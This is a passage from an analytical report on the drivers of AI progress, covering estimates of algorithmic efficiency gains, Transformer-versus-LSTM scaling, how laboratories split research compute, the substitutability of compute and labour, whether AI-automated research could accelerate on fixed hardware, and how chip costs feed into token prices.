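Here *k* is the benefit of additional compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences in performance within a generation give *k*. Its average over three generations was 0.168. With *k* known, *b* accounts for the performance that compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would mean multiplying compute by e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about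 six, each year.

This estimate is also very uncertain, because each generation has only four models. The value of *k* from Llama 2 implies a fourfold gain a year, while the value from Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold gain. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The central estimate rises to ninefold for models with the best methods for their date, rather than the most capable ones.

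These studies and the price trend for chips allow a rough division of progress between hardware and algorithms. Hernandez and Brown multiplied their 25-fold algorithmic gain by 2018 by the 300,000-fold increase since 2012 in the compute used for the largest AI experiments. If hardware efficiency doubled every two years, it accounts for only a factor of eight in that increase. The table's figures for the other two studies are based on an assumed 37% annual growth in price-performance. The percentages are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

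| Study | Cheaper hardware, per year | More spending, per year | Better algorithms, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2018 | 1.4× (13%) | 5.8× (67%) | 1.7× (20%) |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2014–2023 | 1.4× (12%) | 3.4× (46%) | 3.0× (42%) |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone*, up to 2025 | 1.4× (10%) | 3.3× (36%) | 5.9× (54%) |

Cheaper hardware directly accounts for only 10% to 13% of progress in each case, because budgets and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than price-performance. The rising share for algorithms isn't good evidence that algorithmic progress sped up, since the three studies measure different tasks in different ways. *Secret Sauce* attributes much less progress to algorithms. It compares a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers share with nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute, and attributes 19% of the total to the shared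 methods.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by one of the researchers behind the 2024 study, found estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Some comparisons give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold gain a year.

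Several well-known estimates cluster around three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading. Some measure the compute needed to train a model, while another measures the cost of running one.

### What the Transformer was worth at different scales

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT (first released in November 2025, since revised), looks for the source of such large gains.

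Researchers began with ablation experiments, removing one improvement at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Without a better arrangement of normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, the model needed 1.87 times as much compute. It needed 1.67 times as much without a newer way to adjust the weights, and 1.44 times as much without a newer way to represent word order. Most of the other improvements had smaller effects.

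These gains don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the full Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary. If the separate gains multiplied, the LSTM would need 21.7 times as much compute as the Transformer, but it needed only 7.9 times as much. Removing one part can exaggerate its value, because designers chose the other parts to work with it. Even with generous published estimates for improvements that the team didn't test, such as better data, the total gain was only about 76-fold, almost 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

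The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. After subtracting irreducible loss, they fitted these curves, where *C* is training compute in FLOP:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

The Transformer's loss falls faster, so its advantage grows with compute. Let *g* be the number of times as much compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with *C*. Setting the two losses equal gives:

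39.7 × (*gC*)<sup>−0.067</sup> = 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

*g* ≈ 9.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> × *C*<sup>0.39</sup>

The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows with scale, becoming 2.4 times as large with each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. If the curves continue, an LSTM would need about 220 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The smaller improvements since 2017, however, help small and large models by similar factors, since a Transformer without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's.

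A second change, in how developers balance model size and training text, also matters more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of their additional compute into larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model. With 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens of text, while the Chinchilla formula gives one with 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Using the Chinchilla balance, a developer could match the Kaplan-style model with about 27% of the compute, a 3.7-fold gain. This assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

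Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from a better balance between parameters and training text, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

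The estimated total grows 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The paper compares this with 2.8-fold for the 2024 estimate, but a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years is only 2.5-fold a year, so the two results are closer than that comparison suggests. For a model trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

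### Algorithmic progress that depends on compute

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with scale, some of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if researchers invented nothing new but developers kept increasing compute at the usual rate, the efficiency of the newest models would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but wouldn't rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. That 63% growth would end as soon as compute stopped growing, so a forecast that extrapolates it assumes that compute will keep growing.

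At 2017 compute budgets, switching from an LSTM to a Transformer was already worth about a 77-fold increase in compute. The researchers who invented the Transformer deserve the credit for that gain, so it would be wrong to attribute 88% of algorithmic progress to hardware. By 2023, the two scale-dependent changes were together worth about a 1,300-fold increase, so larger training runs had made them about 17 times as valuable.

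Cheaper chips supplied about 22% of the growth in training compute. On that basis, they account for a little under twofold of the 17-fold increase, and higher spending accounts for about ninefold. Moving this credit from algorithms to hardware and spending in the table would raise the share of cheaper hardware in 2014–2023 from 12% to about 15% and lower the share of algorithms from 42% to about 30%. Most of the credit would go to higher spending.

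Even this division is partly arbitrary, because better algorithms make additional compute more useful. On the fitted curves, doubling the compute lowers an LSTM's reducible loss by 4.5% and a Transformer's by 6.2%. Cheaper chips would therefore have led to less improvement without the Transformer, which would itself have been a much smaller advance if training runs had not grown.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, treats the pattern as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress won't work unless compute is limited too. It finds only weak evidence in the pattern that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future.

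### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

The weakest part of the MIT study is its extrapolation from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models in three days on eight GPUs, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude. A small error in an exponent becomes a huge error when extrapolated that far. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, so the experiments can't show that the estimate was too high.

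The conclusion that most of the gain came from two changes holds up better, because they accounted for more than half of the gain, measured in logarithms, in all of these tests. But that result still assumes the curves stay straight.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale, but very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap or change the slope. However, the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages might have widened the gap because Transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long texts.

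### Better data and hidden compute

Gundlach and colleagues didn't test the effect of training data. The regression in the 2024 study can't separate better text from better use of text either, so both count as algorithmic progress. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. All the recipes used Transformers, so the result doesn't conflict with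 the large gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The compute savings overlap more than this suggests. Together, the 2025 recipe and text improved on the 2019 pair by 57% a year, or about 15-fold in six years. As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains (12-fold and 3.7-fold) would have exaggerated the total, giving 44-fold.

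The result might not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han scored their models mainly on easy multiple-choice questions, and they point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which a test with small models can't measure.

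Some of the gain from better data comes from compute that the usual accounting omits. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training compute is counted, that is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the compute used to train BERT. The same problem arises when developers use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. For this reason, the *Rosetta Stone* study excluded models known to be distilled.

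Most of these estimates also omit training done after pre-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, though they also cost much more to run. Companies publish too little about the compute used for this later training for anyone to calculate a reliable trend. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on larger training runs.

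### The hardware lottery

Operation counts don't measure how well an algorithm suits the chips that run it. During training, an LSTM has to process a passage one token at a time, which may leave much of a GPU idle, while a Transformer can process the whole passage at once. The Transformer's advantage is therefore probably larger in time and money than in FLOP. FlashAttention, a popular way to organise part of a Transformer's computation, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so FLOP counts don't capture its benefit.

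Hooker's "hardware lottery" is the idea that available hardware affects which algorithms researchers pursue, as well as how fast those algorithms run. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications involved. The approach became popular only after researchers started using GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games and other graphics. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

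GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program from 2014, needed less than a quarter of AlexNet's compute. Hernandez and Brown quote its designers on how they compromised between theory and hardware. The designers had theoretical reasons to think that a sparse network, in which most connections are missing, would work well, but the chips of the time were much better at dense matrix calculations. They therefore looked for a design that used dense calculations but kept some of the benefit of sparsity.

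Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because compute kept growing. If so, decades of cheaper chips helped determine which methods they looked for, and no regression on finished models would attribute that influence to the chips.

It is hard to say how much hardware affects which ideas succeed, because nobody can observe the ideas that would have won on different hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs. They may have lost for that reason or because they were a worse idea.

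## Computing power as an input to AI research

AI researchers find better methods largely by running experiments. A researcher with an idea for training models more efficiently first tests it on a small model, compares the result with that of the usual method, and moves on to larger models if the idea still looks good. Researchers call the compute used in these tests experimental compute.

Suppose a team has $1 million a month for compute and each experiment costs $10,000. If the price of compute halves, the team can run 200 experiments a month instead of 100. It can also run 100 experiments of twice the size, which helps because some methods improve small models but not large ones. Or it can put twice as many chips on each experiment and finish it in roughly half the time. Speed matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, because the team can't run those in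 parallel.

Old AI experiments have become cheap to repeat. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimates that the training runs behind the original Transformer took 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on one machine with eight GPUs. A single H100 running at 40% of its listed speed could repeat them in 28 hours, for less than $80 at October 2026 rental prices. New research hasn't become this cheap, because researchers now run much larger experiments.

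Laboratories use chips to run experiments. AI agents now also write code, start experiments and read the results, so chips can replace some of the researchers' time as well.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs, which produce the versions that a company releases. Most of that $500 million was probably for GPT-4.5, which trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 GPUs for three to five and a half months. The middle of those ranges gives a cost near $400 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

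These figures are rough. They come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast. OpenAI also spread the cost of its research compute over several years in its accounts, and Epoch AI had to guess that the period was two years.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, show a similar pattern. Both had to disclose their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with 10% at OpenAI.

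A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some experiments and spend more of its money on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training costs are very uncertain. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while researchers fix bugs or wait for the next run.

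The compute used in a model's final training run can be a poor guide to how much compute a laboratory uses for research. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Compute is also the largest cost at every AI company for which Epoch AI found a breakdown.

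| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for inference | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other together) | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

### The research production function

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs turn into output. For AI research, a common version is:

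improvement in algorithms per year = θ × *A*<sup>φ</sup> × *F*<sup>λ</sup>

*A* is the current quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ reflects how earlier progress affects the search for new ideas. If φ is below one, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is below one if people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. *F* is research effort, which combines research compute, *K*, with research labour, *L*:

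*F* = (γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises compute per researcher by σ%.

The table starts from one unit of each input with equal weights, keeps the staff the same and adds compute.

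| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the compute | Research effort with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.98× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 35× |

At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling compute raises research effort by only 8%, and multiplying it by 100 adds almost nothing more, because researchers can't think of enough good experiments or make sense of all the results. At 2.58, doubling compute raises effort by 47%, and a hundredfold increase raises it 35-fold, because researchers can try almost everything instead of working out in advance what to try.

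Because the weights are equal, the same numbers apply to a laboratory that adds labour and keeps its compute fixed. If AI agents gave it the equivalent of 100 times its current staff, its research effort could rise by 8% or 35-fold, depending on the elasticity.

For small changes in an input, a laboratory's budget is a better guide to the effect on research effort than the elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by that input's share of research costs. At MiniMax and Z.ai, compute made up about three quarters of the combined spending on research compute and staff, so 10% more compute would raise research effort by about 7.5%. A 37% improvement in price-performance would let the same budget buy roughly 27% more research effort.

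Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI research effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff and experimental compute have each done so. Cheaper chips would directly account for about a fifth of this growth on a logarithmic scale, almost the same as their share of the growth in training compute.

### Two opposite estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity at leading AI laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and used the way laboratories respond to prices:

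ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If the price of compute halves relative to wages and a laboratory responds by using four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is two. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and compute prices from GPU rental rates.

The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose more than in proportion to that fall in relative price.

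The first version treats a FLOP as equally useful to researchers in 2014 and 2024. But if researchers have to test their ideas on models close in size to the best ones, the compute they need grows with those models. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. If compute per dollar improves 1.37-fold in a year while training runs grow 4.1-fold, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs three times as much as it did the year before. In this version, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them, as firms do when they have no good substitute for an input.

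The second version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

It isn't possible to tell from the data which version is right, mainly because they don't include research compute. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. An incorrect ratio wouldn't matter if the real one were constant, but they acknowledge that if it changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. Their assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they are estimating how laboratories use an input that never varies in their data. OpenAI had a smaller final run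 and a larger research budget in 2025, which suggests that the real ratio can change a lot.

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute also undermines a test of the baseline. If the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the estimated elasticity, but the estimate drops from 2.58 to −0.10. The assumption makes training compute part of the outcome that the regression tries to explain, and this alone could have caused the drop.

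The baseline estimate also changes with the data and method. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different method of calculating compute prices, it is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 means that compute and labour are weak complements rather than substitutes.

Finally, compute became cheaper in the same years that investors put large sums into AI, so laboratories might have made some of the purchases that the regression attributes to lower prices anyway. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages to predict what each laboratory had to pay, and got similar results, but the correction doesn't make up for the missing data on research compute.

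### How much compute did past innovations need?

Barnett took a more direct approach and looked up the experiments behind 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett totaled the operations in the published experiments and, separately, the speeds of the chips that ran them.

Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations. Several of these reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a method for splitting training across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

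Among the innovations that needed substantial compute, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware slightly more than doubled each year. Barnett compares this with hardware price-performance, which grew about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth in operations. Research teams must have paid for most of the rest with larger budgets.

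Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible if no team could use more than eight H100s. A limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends continue to 2028, though, the median innovation will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, so an eight-H100 limit would exclude far more.

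This count gives every innovation the same weight, although Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain to two, the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance. The Transformer would easily have fitted within the limit. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or around six years on eight H100s running at 40% of their listed speed. Smaller experiments might have revealed the same rule, but they couldn't have confirmed that it held for a model of that size.

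The Transformer is a less clear case than it looks, because its advantage over older designs grew with scale. A team with eight H100s could have invented it and seen that it was better, but not how much better it would become. Laboratories also need large tests to decide which of their many promising ideas to put into an expensive training run. Barnett's figures leave out much of this later testing, as well as the failed experiments that researchers didn't publish.

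Researchers with only eight H100s could, however, adapt by running the chips for longer, giving up on weak ideas sooner, and looking for methods that take little compute to test. Barnett gives fairly good evidence that small teams can invent useful methods, but much weaker evidence about how fast the best models would improve if everyone had less compute.

### AI agents compete with experiments for chips

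In 2026, laboratories began to use a lot of compute in place of human research time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. $600 would rent nine H100s for 24 hours at $2.74 an hour each, though the agents probably needed fewer chips because OpenAI's prices include a profit margin.

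Median daily spending rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the spending has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last long, since another year of it would take the median from $600 to about $2.5 million a day.

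Agents' share of OpenAI's research compute has also grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote the company as saying that the share going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less.

By August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. That figure measures running time, and people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents did very little of the high-level planning.

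OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew over that period. The company says compute is a limit that may become more important as other obstacles disappear.

In August, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run Astra as a security measure. Within a week, the number of GPUs doing reinforcement learning with models of Astra's class fell 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Chips were evidently scarce enough that researchers had other experiments waiting, although these may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

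Hardware progress may also favour agents over pre-training experiments, because the world's capacity for agentic inference has recently grown much faster than its capacity for arithmetic.

### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

If AI agents could do all the work of AI researchers, better AI would mean more and better researchers, who would then improve AI further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could plausibly make progress faster and faster even if the number of chips stayed the same.

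Forethought illustrates the argument with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and the doubling after that takes even longer. If the next doubling takes only three papers, they need six weeks, and each later doubling comes faster than the last. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

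The returns to software research, *r*, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*−1</sup> times as long as the one before. With an *r* of 0.7, each takes 35% longer, and with an *r* of 3, each takes 37% less time. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for computer chess, linear programming, the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and programs for logic problems range from 0.8 to 3.5.

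Most of these estimates compare progress with the number of researchers. Those researchers also had more compute every year, which may explain some of the progress. That part of the progress would stop if their hardware stayed the same.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution. In the production function above, *r* equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), and the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive become:

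| Elasticity between compute and labour | What accelerating progress on fixed hardware requires |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* above 1 ÷ labour's share of research costs |
| Below 1 | φ above 1 |

Forethought's threshold of one is therefore correct only if compute and labour are good substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution is one and labour accounts for a quarter to a third of research costs, *r* has to exceed three or four, and nearly all the published estimates are lower. If the elasticity is below one, φ would have to exceed one. In that case, progress would already be accelerating with a fixed human staff and fixed compute, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

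Forethought accepts that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments and that training each new model could take months, but argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If a method makes training four times as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally good model on the same chips in a quarter of the time.

Whether this reply works depends on how large the experiments have to be. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month at the size of its best model, and a new method doubles training efficiency. The laboratory can now run 20 experiments a month that reach the old model's performance. But if researchers have to test ideas on models that match the new best model, each experiment takes as many operations as before, so they can still run only ten. This is why better algorithms don't relieve the shortage in Whitfill and Wu's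 second version.

AI systems doing research could still get around the limit if they were better than people at learning from small experiments. If they could draw the same conclusions from models a tenth of the size, the laboratory could run 100 experiments a month instead of ten. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability stays constant. Their estimates provide no evidence on how much this ability might improve, because they come from years when people did almost all the research.

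### What the 2026 models include and leave out

Cunningham and colleagues describe three roles for compute. Training compute makes models more capable, experimental compute helps researchers find better algorithms, and inference compute runs the AI systems that do research.

Their calculation leaves out the feedback from revenue to chip purchases and asks whether progress would accelerate without more compute or people:

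return to research × increase in research effort per point of capability × increase in capability from better algorithms > 1

Here a point of capability is a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor at about 1 and the third at 6.5, so each point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. They estimate the actual increase from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. The best models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is less than the required 15%.

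Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the benefit, and because quadrupling staff productivity doesn't quadruple research effort if experiments also need chips. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is one and labour makes up a third of research costs, effort would rise only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. But the benefit has been growing, so the current effect may be larger than the average since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

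Their formula accounts for every bottleneck in its middle factor, which is how strongly research effort responds to capability, so it doesn't require guessing the elasticity between compute and labour. But this response would weaken as compute for experiments ran short, and measuring it today wouldn't show how soon that would happen.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do. Progress on fixed hardware accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It has to need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can do more research. It also has to learn the remaining tasks, or the work that only people can do will limit overall progress.

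Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must exceed one. The baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks. Both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the simulations rely on noisy data and on the model being literally true. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, and nearly half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from not knowing how fast efficiency improves.

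This model uses chips only to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the AI researchers never have to wait for one. Tadepalli calls this omission critical. The omission also affects the estimated return for efficiency, which is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff. If compute made up three quarters of research input and tripled every year, that return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9.

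Laboratories could settle much of this disagreement with data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, and using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expected little extra progress from doubling either alone but a lot from doubling both, compute and labour would be complements.

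## How hardware costs feed into the price of using AI

Cheaper chips lower the cost of each answer an AI model gives, but what users pay also depends on how many tokens a chip produces, how much of the day it sits idle and how much profit the provider makes.

### From a chip to a million tokens

An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025. If its owner runs it for five years, or 43,800 hours, it costs 59 cents an hour. Large cloud companies assume similar lifetimes. Amazon writes off some of its servers over five years, and Microsoft and Alphabet write off theirs over six years, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. If better chips made the H100 worthless after two years, it would cost $1.48 an hour.

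Electricity adds less. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 11 cents an hour. The H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so about $2 remains for the rest of the server, the network, the building, staff, interest and the owner's profit.

Providers usually charge by the million tokens, with one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). The cost of output follows from the rent:

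cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour

When the 70-billion-parameter model runs on eight linked H100s with their memory full of conversations, each chip could in theory generate 2,300 tokens per second. The table adds more realistic assumptions one at a time and leaves out the cost of processing prompts.

| Assumption added | Tokens per chip per hour | Dollars per million output tokens |
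|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed, always busy | 8.3 million | $0.33 |
| 30% of theoretical speed | 2.5 million | $1.10 |
| Busy half of the time | 1.2 million | $2.21 |
| Provider keeps a 40% margin | 1.2 million | $3.68 |

The 30% is the share of peak bandwidth that Epoch AI found in real tests. The 40% is roughly Anthropic's 2025 margin, according to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026). The assumption that chips are busy half the time is a guess, and it doubles the cost. At $3.68 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs the user about a fifth of a cent.

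Only about 13% of the answer's final price pays for the H100. If the chip's purchase price halved and nothing else changed, the answer would get 6% or 7% cheaper. A chip that produced twice as many tokens for the same rent would halve the answer's price. Hardware progress therefore lowers prices for users mainly through chips that produce more tokens per hour, and much less through cheaper existing chips.

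Margins vary far more than the table suggests. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model too, and their prices indicate roughly what it costs to serve. Zhang and colleagues compared 43 of these open-weight models and found that the developer typically charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest outside host. If the cheapest host charges roughly what the service costs, the developer's margin is about 73%. By the same measure, the median margin was 83% for Alibaba, 10% for DeepSeek and zero for Cohere. These figures are rough because the cheapest host may be losing money to win customers.

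### The price of a fixed test score

The price of a token is a poor measure of progress because tokens from different models aren't equally useful. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked what it costs to reach a given score on a test instead. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted this equation:

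log(cost of the test) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β<sub>2</sub> × time

Here β<sub>2</sub> measures how quickly the cost changes for models with the same score. The main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer who cared only about score and cost wouldn't choose it.

The three tests cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock version of the AIME) and repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified). The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach the same score, with 90% confidence intervals.

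| Test | All models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) |
| AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

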